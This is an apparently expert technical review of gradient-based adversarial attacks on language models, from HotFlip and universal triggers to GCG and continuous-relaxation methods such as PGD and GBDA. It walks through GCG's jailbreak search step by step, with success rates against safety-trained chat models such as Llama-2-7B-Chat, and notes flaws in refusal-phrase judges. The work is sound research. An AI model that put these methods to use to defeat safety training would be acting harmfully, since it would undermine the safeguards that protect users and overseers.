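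Targets drawn from the full range of token probabilities were much harder to reach, and on Falcon-7b the search reached only 46% of them. But among the targets it did reach, unlikely tokens needed hardly longer prompts than likely ones. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, so a low probability before the attack is poor protection.

The 46% agrees surprisingly well with Fort's result for a model a hundred times smaller, where an attack needed 11.7 tokens to force one random output token half the time. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, because the searches and vocabularies differ.

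A failed search doesn't prove that an output is out of reach, so these percentages are lower bounds. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a single attention layer, the self-attention control theorem. Let $y_i$ be the layer's output at position $i$ without the attacker's tokens, and let $g_i = \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$ be the softmax denominator in that case. Adding $k$ control tokens with scores $s_{iu}$ and values $v_u$ changes the output to

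$$z_i = \frac{g_i\, y_i + \sum_{u=1}^{k} e^{s_{iu}} v_u}{g_i + \sum_{u=1}^{k} e^{s_{iu}}}.$$

For $z_i$ to equal the attacker's target, the control tokens have to cancel $y_{i,\perp}$, the part of $y_i$ at right angles to the target. If their scores are at most $\alpha$ and their values have length at most $\beta$, their sum in the numerator has length at most $k e^{\alpha}\beta$. The target is therefore unreachable if, at any position $i$,

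$$\lVert y_{i,\perp} \rVert > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta}{g_i}.$$

In the theorem, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ follow from the layer's weights and the largest permitted input vectors. The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so fewer outputs are provably unreachable when the prompt is longer.

The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Suppose there are 50 fixed tokens with score 0, $\alpha = 2$, and no value is longer than 1. The right-hand side is then about $0.15k$. Since $y_i$ is an average of values, its length can't exceed 1, so the bound no longer restricts it once there are seven control tokens. Trained models also allow much higher scores. The GPT-2 and BERT figures in the previous section imply scores of around 100, and $e^{100}$ is more than $10^{43}$.

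*When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of this field, also describes optimized prompts as giving lower bounds on the reachable set and theory as giving upper bounds. The gap between these bounds remains wide. *GenCtrl* (2026) argues that earlier control theory for generative models often relies on impractical assumptions. It instead estimates reachable sets by sampling, and its guarantees hold with a stated probability.

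### Features that share dimensions

The third account starts from how networks represent concepts. Many researchers think of a *feature*, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations move in that direction. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that used these extra directions to store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. The networks did this when each feature was absent from most inputs.

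The final step of a language model forces something similar. In gpt-oss-120b, 2,880 numbers have to produce scores for 201,088 tokens, or about 70 tokens per dimension, so the directions for the tokens can't all be at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the same point about Llama 3. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ of length 1 and strength $a_i$, the network reads feature $j$ as

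$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

When the network reads one feature, the other features that overlap with it add interference, which is the sum of their contributions to the reading. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference stays small and the network can filter it out by ignoring readings below a threshold. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their contributions all push the reading in the same direction.

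Suppose 800 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1. Activating only the target with strength 1 raises its reading by 1. Spreading a change of the same overall length across all 801 features can raise it by $\sqrt{1 + 800 \times 0.1^2} = 3$, with each of the other 800 activated at a strength of only about 0.03. The arithmetic is the same as for pixels, so Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a refinement of the linearity argument, in which the overlaps determine which small changes add up.

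Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended Elhage and colleagues' work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, training 30 toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions and varying how often each feature occurred. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in the toy models superposition and robustness influenced each other.

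Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet18, an image classifier, but there they could only test indirectly whether robustness affects superposition, and not any other link between the two. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the classifier's activations from a few features at a time, and its errors were smaller on more robust versions of ResNet18. They take this as a sign of less superposition, though the activations may have become easier to rebuild for some other reason.

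In experiments first published in 2025, Stevinson and colleagues tested toy classifiers and vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. In the toy classifiers, the changes that gradient attacks found nearly matched the ones calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the toy network had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

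The evidence from the vision transformers is weaker. With ten classes squeezed into two dimensions before the final step, the overlaps predicted the pattern of an attack well (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten dimensions they hardly did (0.16). Shi and colleagues point out, however, that robustness was low throughout and barely changed with the number of dimensions. Overlap in the last layer seems to have shaped the attacks without determining whether they succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

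Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between more features and less robustness. They estimated the number of features in several small image classifiers from how evenly a sparse autoencoder spread its activity. Adversarial training sometimes increased that number while making the network more robust.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, got the opposite result in toy models and suggests this is because adversarial training makes a network drop features that are easy to disrupt. In one test with 30 strong and 70 weak features, the trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But the test's design made this outcome rather likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attacker's budget was about 1, enough to change any of them by several times its maximum value.

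Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally. None of these experiments attacked a language model.

### Larger models and different training

Taken alone, the linearity argument implies that wider networks are more vulnerable, unless their weights shrink to compensate. Fort's formula implies the same for attacks on embeddings, because $\kappa$ grows with $d$. For token swaps, however, the attacker's tokens and the target tokens carry the same number of bits each, so width cancels out of the formula and the multiplier is $1/\chi$. A larger model should then be no easier or harder to attack with text unless its training changes $\chi$. Superposition gives no clear prediction, since a larger model has more room for its features but may also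 learn more of them.

The most useful test comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into text classifiers and attacked them with 10-token GCG suffixes. For judging film reviews, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. For spam detection, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than a 124-million-parameter one. For comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5, a newer model family, were similarly mixed.

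This counts against any account in which size alone decides. Fort's prediction for token swaps comes closest, but it doesn't explain the film reviews.

Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. After five rounds, the success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. The models' width and vocabulary had not changed, so counting dimensions or bits can't explain the drop. In Fort's terms the training raised $\chi$, but his theory doesn't explain why or predict by how much. Superposition offers a possible mechanism, since training might rearrange the overlaps, but Howe and colleagues did not measure them.

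Training against suffixes also did not reliably protect models from attack tokens at the start of the prompt, regardless of model size.

### A defect or the price of following instructions

A user who types "Answer only with the word blue" wants an unlikely word to become likely. An assistant that couldn't do this would be of little use, so the ability of prompts to produce unlikely outputs is not in itself a flaw. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this argument. It defines a meaning as a set of sentences that count as equivalent, and proves under its assumptions that suitable prompts can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaning. An adversary can use the same ability, so the paper suggests building safeguards into the step that picks each token, to turn the chatbot away before it reaches an undesirable state. Fort cites related work by Wang and colleagues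 in which larger models are easier to jailbreak because they follow instructions better.

But this argument covers only meaningful sentences. Bhargava and colleagues note that Soatto and colleagues' theory makes no predictions about gibberish, which is what GCG usually produces. A string of word fragments that changes "green" to "blue" contains no instruction a person could recognize, and users would lose nothing if the model ignored it. This kind of control is a tradeoff only if removing it would make the model worse at something else.

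Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a robust model has to give up some of the extra capacity that superposition provides. But Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, which suggests otherwise. For narrow tasks such as spam detection, then, much of the vulnerability looks like a defect that training can reduce with little loss of accuracy.

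A general-purpose chatbot may have less spare capacity. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training added features to image classifiers when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and removed them when the task was complex or the network was small.

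## Choosing token swaps by gradient, from HotFlip to GCG

An attacker who wants a model to continue "Fresh grass has the colour" with "blue" could try replacing each token in the prompt with every other token in the vocabulary, as Fort did on a very small model. This takes too many runs on larger models, so since 2017 researchers have used a single gradient to predict the effect of every swap. These predictions take little compute but are often wrong, and the methods differ mainly in how much they rely on the predictions.

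### Predicting the effect of a swap

Take one position in the prompt and keep everything else fixed. The loss $L$ then depends only on the embedding at that position, and a swap moves this embedding from $e_{\text{old}}$ to $e_{\text{new}}$. Imagine making the move gradually, along a straight line through points that belong to no token. The gradient at $e_{\text{old}}$ gives the rate at which the loss changes at the start of the line. If that rate stayed constant all the way, the total change would be

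$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla L.$$

This first-order estimate of a swap can also be derived from one-hot vectors. The embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has the entry $e_v \cdot \nabla L$ for token $v$. A swap changes the old token's entry in the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and the new token's from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in loss is the new token's gradient entry minus the old token's. One forward pass, one backward pass and one multiplication by the embedding table therefore give estimates for every token at every position.

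Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −1). For a candidate at (0, 1), the step is (−1, 1), and the estimated change in the loss is $-1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = -1.5$. The table gives the estimates for this candidate and two others. Its last column gives the true changes for one possible loss with this gradient, where the true change is the estimate plus the squared length of the step.

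| Candidate | Step from (1, 0) | Estimated change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The swap to (0, 1) has the best estimate, but it raises the loss. Only (1, 0.5) lowers it. An attacker who runs the model on the two candidates with the best estimates will correctly choose (1, 0.5).

The error comes from the curvature of the loss, which matters more for longer steps. The estimate would be nearly exact if networks were as close to linear over the length of a token swap as Goodfellow and colleagues argue they are over small changes. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that a long step in a poor direction can get a better estimate than a short step in a good one, because the estimate multiplies the step's length by how well it lines up with the direction of steepest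 descent. In the example, a fourth token at (−3, 0) would have the lowest estimate, −2, although its step points 63 degrees away from that direction. With the curved loss above, it would raise the loss by 14.

### HotFlip and universal triggers

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the estimate to attack a classifier that read news stories character by character. The classifier combined a convolutional and a recurrent network, so it was not a transformer, and it sorted stories into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. To cause wrong labels, they looked for the character change with the largest predicted *increase* in the loss. They treated an insertion or deletion as a series of character changes, because it shifts the rest of the word by one place. In one story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" switched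 the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

Most stories needed several changes, which HotFlip found with a beam search. This method keeps a fixed number of partly altered texts (here ten), extends each one and again keeps the most promising. The search recomputed the gradient after every change, but it ranked texts by the sum of their changes' estimated effects on the loss instead of measuring each text's exact loss. When allowed to alter up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence counted. When the threshold was 50% confidence, it altered 4.2% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at labelling the stories fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Training the classifier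 on altered stories lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%.

Swapping words was much harder. To preserve the meaning of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and ruled out function words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

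Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, stopped trying to preserve the input's meaning and looked for one string, a trigger, that would work when added to any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, such as positive film reviews, and used the average in the swap estimate. Their search began with a trigger like "the the the", shortlisted the best tokens for each position by this estimate, and went through the positions from left to right with a beam search. Unlike HotFlip, it ranked candidates by their actual loss on the batch.

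A three-word trigger placed in front of positive reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. For a reading comprehension task, the trigger was a fixed answer surrounded by optimized tokens, with "new york" as the answer for "where" questions, for example. The model returned the planted answer to "who", "when" and "where" questions nearly half the time. The researchers also found triggers that made GPT-2, the only transformer they attacked, continue harmless text with abuse.

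Some triggers work for understandable reasons, unlike those made of fragments with no apparent connection to the output. In one task, a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When one common negation word was added to second sentences that do follow, the model labeled 99.4% of them contradictions. Wallace and colleagues connect this to a known bias in the training data, where such words strongly suggest the answer "contradiction". The gradient search found a shortcut that the model had learned from that data.

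### AutoPrompt and ARCA

The same search can also find prompts that *help* a model. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used *AutoPrompt* to study what BERT and RoBERTa had learned before any training on a specific task. Both are masked language models, transformers that fill in a blank in a sentence. For film reviews, AutoPrompt placed a few trigger tokens between the review and the blank and searched for tokens that made the right kind of word likely to fill it. At each step it chose one trigger position, used the gradient to pick the $k$ most promising tokens for that position ($k$ was 10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments), and ran the model with each of them. It kept the token that gave the correct labels the highest probability on a different set of reviews from those used to compute the gradient.

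With the resulting prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. On a test of factual knowledge, the models' first guess was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. The prompts that produced these gains were mostly strings of unrelated words, which Shin and colleagues say would be hard to construct by intuition.

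In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) aimed to find unwanted behaviour before a model's release. Their method, ARCA, changes one token at a time, as AutoPrompt does. AutoPrompt takes the gradient at the current token, whereas ARCA puts several random tokens at that position in turn, takes the gradient at each, and averages the gradients before ranking the vocabulary. Jones and colleagues reasoned that first-order estimates get worse with distance from the token where the gradient is taken, so gradients from several tokens should describe the loss better across the whole vocabulary.

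A direct comparison suggests that ARCA's averaging helps. The methods searched for prompts that make GPT-2 produce particular short outputs, a task in which averaging is the only relevant difference between ARCA and AutoPrompt. For three-token outputs, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and GBDA, an attack that replaces the choice of tokens with a continuous relaxation, 4%. These rates count only outputs that at least one run of any method produced, since some outputs may be impossible to produce. When the outputs were the names of the 100 US senators, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%.

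ARCA can also search for the output along with the prompt. For instance, an auditor might want any French prompt that the model continues in English, without fixing the English words in advance. Changing an output token affects both how likely that token is after the preceding text and how likely the following tokens are. A single run of the model gives the first effect exactly for the whole vocabulary, so ARCA needs the gradient only for the second. The plain gradient misses the first effect, and for the last token of the output it is zero. In a search for inoffensive prompts with toxic continuations, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

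### Failures on chat models

Carlini and colleagues tried two methods on Vicuna, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA did better, but its success rate was only 8%. On GPT-2, which has no chat training, ARCA had succeeded in 84% of cases with the attack tokens after the question and 67% with them before it. Carlini and colleagues then built test cases that were certain to have a solution, to find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak.

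For example, a language model almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it is likely to close the bracket. A closing bracket after "Barack" is therefore a rare output that some input is known to produce. Carlini and colleagues found many such cases on GPT-2 by brute force. They put every possible short string, or a random million if there were too many, in front of a Wikipedia passage and chose as the target the least likely token that any string produced. The attack then had to produce that target with the same number of tokens.

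ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%, respectively. Brute force solves every case by construction, so the test shows only that both methods regularly miss solutions that exist, not that random guessing is a better attack in general.

### GCG step by step

A few weeks later, Zou and colleagues published GCG. In the grass example, the attacker begins by adding 20 placeholder tokens, typically exclamation marks, after the prompt, then repeats five steps.

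1. Run the model on the prompt, the 20 tokens, the template's closing marker and the target "blue", all as one input. This gives the token-forcing loss, $-\log p(\text{blue})$. If the target has several tokens, the same single run gives the probability of each, because all the earlier ones are already in the input.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors at all 20 positions. For gpt-oss-120b this is a table of 20 by 201,088 numbers.
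3. At every position, shortlist the $k = 256$ tokens with the most negative entries. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Draw a batch of 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, by picking a random position and then a random token from that position's list. Run the model on each of the 512 altered prompts to get its exact loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest exact loss and discard the other 511.

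In step 3, the old token's gradient entry doesn't matter, because it is the same for every candidate at a given position. In step 5, the algorithm as Zou and colleagues wrote it compares the 512 candidates only with one another. If all of them are worse than the current suffix, the least bad one still replaces it and the loss goes up. The attacker can keep a copy of the best suffix found so far.

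These steps work with any loss that has a gradient. For a jailbreak, the target is the opening of a compliant answer. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find strings that have the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt. Their loss measures how differently the model continues the two. Researchers still use the algorithm in its original form, as in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

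### The cost of a search

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which took 512 × 500 = 256,000 test runs and 500 backward passes. Testing every swap at each step would take about two billion runs with gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary, nearly 8,000 times as many. The 256,000 runs lead to at most 500 swaps, or an average of at most 25 per position. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that one search with this batch size took 49 minutes on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It also reports that about 6% of the suffixes GCG tested were repeats, because GCG keeps no record of the suffixes it has tested.

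Almost all of this effort goes into checking token swaps selected using the gradient. AutoPrompt and most attacks that build on GCG structure their search the same way. The less accurately the gradient estimates how a swap changes the loss, the more of this checking is wasted.

### How good the shortlist is

The gradient estimate is nearly useless for ranking swaps within the shortlist. Li, Li and colleagues compared the predicted order of shortlisted swaps with the order of their exact losses on 640 samples. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 means none. It rose to 0.285 when they penalized tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current token's, which supports the view that long steps cause much of the error.

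The shortlist can still be useful, because all its members come from the top of the ranking and may differ little in quality. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG to find prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and recorded which swaps helped. Among 1,024 shortlisted tokens, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly from the top of the list to the bottom, though the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the largest gains. But among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, helpful swaps were more common where the gradient was favourable.

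The gradient thus seems to narrow the vocabulary reasonably well but to rank the remaining 256 or 1,024 tokens poorly. If so, GCG loses little by drawing from its shortlists at random. The filter is also biased, since Cardoso and colleagues found that it ranked some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, near the bottom. They were trying to activate one feature rather than make the model produce a particular text, so the exact pattern may differ for attacks.

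Since the exact tests determine the final choice, even a rough gradient can be good enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this to save time by replacing the backward pass with a predicted gradient, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

GCG's results also depend heavily on luck. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt and compared the final activations. The gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text produced, because the random draws lead the search into different dead ends. Starting from text the model had written gave better results than random tokens in 62% of comparisons. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that no working suffix exists, just as ARCA's failures were weak evidence in the test cases with known solutions.

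### One position or all of them

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt with one difference in the search. AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws candidates from all positions and makes the swap with the lowest exact loss. With the same batch size, both methods run the model the same number of times per step.

To see why this might matter, suppose only 4 of the 20 positions currently have a swap that would lower the loss. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, four out of five steps fail to lower the loss, however many tokens it tests. At each step, GCG's batch of 512 swaps includes about 102 at those four positions, so it has a good chance of finding an improvement.

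There is some evidence that positions differ in this way. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose own gradient entry was positive. The swap estimate already predicts this, though they treat it as a discovery about GCG's behaviour. The predicted change is the new token's entry minus the old one's, so a positive old entry makes the predicted drop larger. In the two-dimensional example, the current token's entry is +0.5, which accounts for a third of the predicted drop of 1.5. GCG's shortlists ignore the old token's entry, and its exact tests partly make up for that by trying many positions.

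The comparison's settings may also have favoured GCG. Zou and colleagues report running both methods with a batch of 512 and $k = 256$. One position with 256 shortlisted tokens allows only 256 different swaps, so at least half of AutoPrompt's 512 tests per step were repeats, unless their version used a longer shortlist than the paper states. Some of GCG's advantage could then come from testing more distinct candidates. Running AutoPrompt with a longer shortlist would have shown how much.

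### Results from 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, another method based on a continuous relaxation. Each method could optimize 20 tokens for 500 steps. In one test, the 20 tokens made up the user's entire message, and the model had to print an exact string that safety training should keep it from producing. These strings averaged 16 tokens. In the other test, the 20 tokens followed a request that the model would normally refuse, and any real attempt to comply counted as a success. Each figure in the table comes from 100 cases, each with its own search.

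| Method | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refused request, Vicuna-7B | Refused request, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat and exact strings, the paper's text gives 55% in one place instead of 57%.

GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is much larger for exact strings than for refused requests. With 100 cases per figure, the gaps of 4 and 11 points on requests could be partly due to chance, but the gaps of 63 and 54 points on strings could not. This fits the explanation based on positions. A jailbreak only has to make the model start complying, after which it usually continues without further help, and on Vicuna even a wasteful search is enough for that. Forcing an exact string of 16 tokens takes many more successful swaps,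 so wasted steps matter more.

Zou and colleagues also optimized a single suffix on 25 requests together by summing their gradients and losses. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this GCG suffix succeeded on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 56% when each request had its own search. The shared suffix scored higher despite not being tailored to each request, but its 84% comes from one search that went well, while the 56% is an average over 100 searches, some of which failed. GCG's results vary so much from run to run that a second shared suffix could have scored quite differently.

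Both models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, but the algorithm still works. In an updated version of their paper, Li, Li and colleagues ran plain GCG with a batch of only 64 on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model released in February 2026. Two AI judges graded the answers for harmfulness, and their grades averaged 77.9%.

The two relaxation methods, PEZ and GBDA, never made either model output an exact target string, even though each optimized 16 sequences at once for every target and kept the best. On this task with Vicuna, the average final loss was 2.3 for PEZ and 2.9 for GBDA, compared with 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 0.1 for GCG.

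## Relaxing tokens into continuous vectors

Continuous relaxation lets each position hold a mixture of tokens instead of a single token. The attacker lowers the loss by ordinary gradient descent, then converts the mixtures back into text. The descent is easy, and the methods differ mainly in how they get back to real tokens. PEZ and GBDA had poor results in 2023, but two other relaxation methods had matched or beaten GCG by the middle of 2024.

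### Mixtures and the rounding problem

A mixture gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a weight $p_v$. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The embedding of the mixture is the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings:

$$e(p) = \sum_v p_v\, e_v$$

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the weighted average of embeddings is the embedding of a real token. The permitted weights form a simplex. With three tokens, this is a triangle with a real token at each corner, and gradient descent can move through the inside. It can also adjust all 20 positions of a suffix at once, while GCG changes one token per step.

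A chatbot's text box accepts only real tokens, so the attacker has to round each mixture to a single token. One rule picks the token with the largest weight, and another picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the mixture. Suppose there are three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, and the loss is zero at (0.1, 0). A mixture of 45% token A and 55% token B lies there. The table gives each token's loss under two loss functions. The first is the squared distance from that point, and the second counts vertical error ten times.

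| Token | Embedding | Weight in the mixture | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 45% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| B | (1, 0) | 55% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C | (0, 0.5) | 0% | 0.26 | 2.51 |

With the first loss, choosing the token with the largest weight gives B, although C is much better and has no weight. With the second loss, choosing the nearest embedding gives C, the worst of the three. In a real suffix the errors also compound, because gradient descent tuned the mixture at each position to the mixtures at the other positions.

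### Sampling tokens from the mixture

GBDA treats the weights as probabilities. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every token at a position a score $\theta_v$ and compute the weights with a noisy softmax, the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde{p}_v = \frac{e^{(\theta_v + g_v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{(\theta_u + g_u)/T}}$$

Here $g_v$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. Without the noise, two tokens with scores 1 and 0 would get weights of 73% and 27% at $T = 1$, and 99.995% and 0.005% at $T = 0.1$. The noise changes which token gets the largest weight from draw to draw. At a low temperature each draw is almost a real token, yet the loss still has a gradient with respect to the scores. GBDA averages the loss over ten draws, updates the scores by gradient descent and repeats this 100 times. It then draws real tokens up to 100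 times, stopping when a draw fools the model.

This worked well on text classifiers. Guo and colleagues attacked classifiers built on GPT-2, BERT and the multilingual model XLM, and cut their accuracy below 10% in almost every test. BERT's accuracy on news stories fell from 95.1% to 2.5%, and altering each story took about 20 seconds. Extra terms in the loss kept the text fluent and close to its original meaning. The search also began at the original text, a good starting point that a search for a jailbreak suffix lacks. With the starting scores in the paper and a vocabulary of 50,000, the original tokens have between 76% and 98% of the weight, so the mixtures start close to real text.

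Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that a low temperature makes each draw nearly one-hot but doesn't make the underlying probabilities settle on one token. If each of 20 positions has five tokens with a probability of 20% each, any particular combination comes up about once in $10^{14}$ draws. A hundred draws are enough to find a successful prompt only if many combinations work.

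Soft-GCG, a recent variant, lowers the temperature from about 2 to 0.1 during the search, then takes the highest-scoring token at each position. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports that it took 2.5 minutes against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and succeeded more often. The speed is more convincing than the success rate, because the judge only checked answers for common refusal phrases. In another experiment in the paper, this judge counted 39% of answers as successes when there was no suffix. With GCG's suffix it counted 76%, while two judges based on AI models found no successes.

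On Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, Soft-GCG's success rate, as scored by the same judge, fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues suggest that Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder. But all sizes share that vocabulary, so it can't by itself explain the decline.

### Rounding before each gradient

PEZ keeps a free vector $x$ at each position and rounds it to the nearest real embedding *before* computing the gradient. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, then apply this gradient to the unrounded vector:

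$$x \leftarrow x - \gamma\, \nabla L\big(\mathrm{round}(x)\big)$$

To see why the unrounded vector matters, suppose embeddings are single numbers, with one token at 0 and another at 1. The gradient at 0 is −1 and the step size $\gamma$ is 0.1. A method that rounds after each step and keeps only the result moves to 0.1, rounds back to 0, and repeats this indefinitely. PEZ keeps the unrounded 0.1 and adds the next step to it, so after six steps it is at 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1. Wen and colleagues took this idea from methods for training networks whose weights can have only a few values.

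PEZ always measures the loss on real tokens, so converting its vectors to tokens at the end doesn't change the measured loss. But its updates follow the same unreliable first-order estimate that GCG uses to shortlist candidates. GCG catches the estimate's errors by computing the actual loss for each shortlisted candidate, and PEZ has no such check.

Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to find useful prompts. In 3,000 steps, it found eight-token prompts that made an image generator produce pictures similar to a given one. Its prompts also raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy at judging film reviews from 81% to 88%, while vectors that never had to become tokens reached 93%. An imperfect prompt still helps in such tasks, but not when the model must print an exact string.

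### Staying on the simplex

Geisler and colleagues work with the weights directly. Their method adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. An ordinary gradient step usually leaves the simplex, so two projections follow it:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi_{\text{entropy}}\big(\Pi_{\text{simplex}}(p - \alpha \nabla L)\big)$$

The first projection finds the nearest point on the simplex. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the final weights sum to one. If a step gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), the projection subtracts 0.15 and returns (0.65, 0.35, 0). The third token now has a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax can't produce because its weights are always positive. In one example on Falcon 7B Instruct, an open chat model, this narrowed the search from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

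The second projection is meant to limit the rounding error by controlling how concentrated the weights are, as measured by the Gini index $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$. The index is 0 when all the weight is on a single token and 0.455 for weights of (0.65, 0.35). As printed, however, the algorithm does the opposite, leaving spread-out weights alone and spreading out those that are too concentrated. This may be a misprint.

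After every step, PGD also rounds each position to the token with the largest weight, runs the model on the resulting text and keeps the best string so far. It can therefore return a good string from an earlier step even if the final mixture rounds to a bad one.

On Vicuna 7B, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests within 60 seconds, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases. PGD's time is averaged over 25 requests attacked in parallel. GCG reached 83% in only about 18 steps, so Vicuna was evidently an easy target. Across the three models tested, PGD reached the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. Removing the entropy projection and a feature that varied the suffix length raised PGD's average loss only from 0.078 to 0.092, a difference not much larger than the margin of error, so most of the gain over GBDA seems to come from optimizing the weights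 directly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reuses PGD's optimization loop with a different loss.

Exponentiated gradient descent needs no separate projection onto the simplex. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient entry, then divide by the sum:

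$$p_v \leftarrow \frac{p_v\, e^{-\eta\, (\nabla L)_v}}{\sum_u p_u\, e^{-\eta\, (\nabla L)_u}}$$

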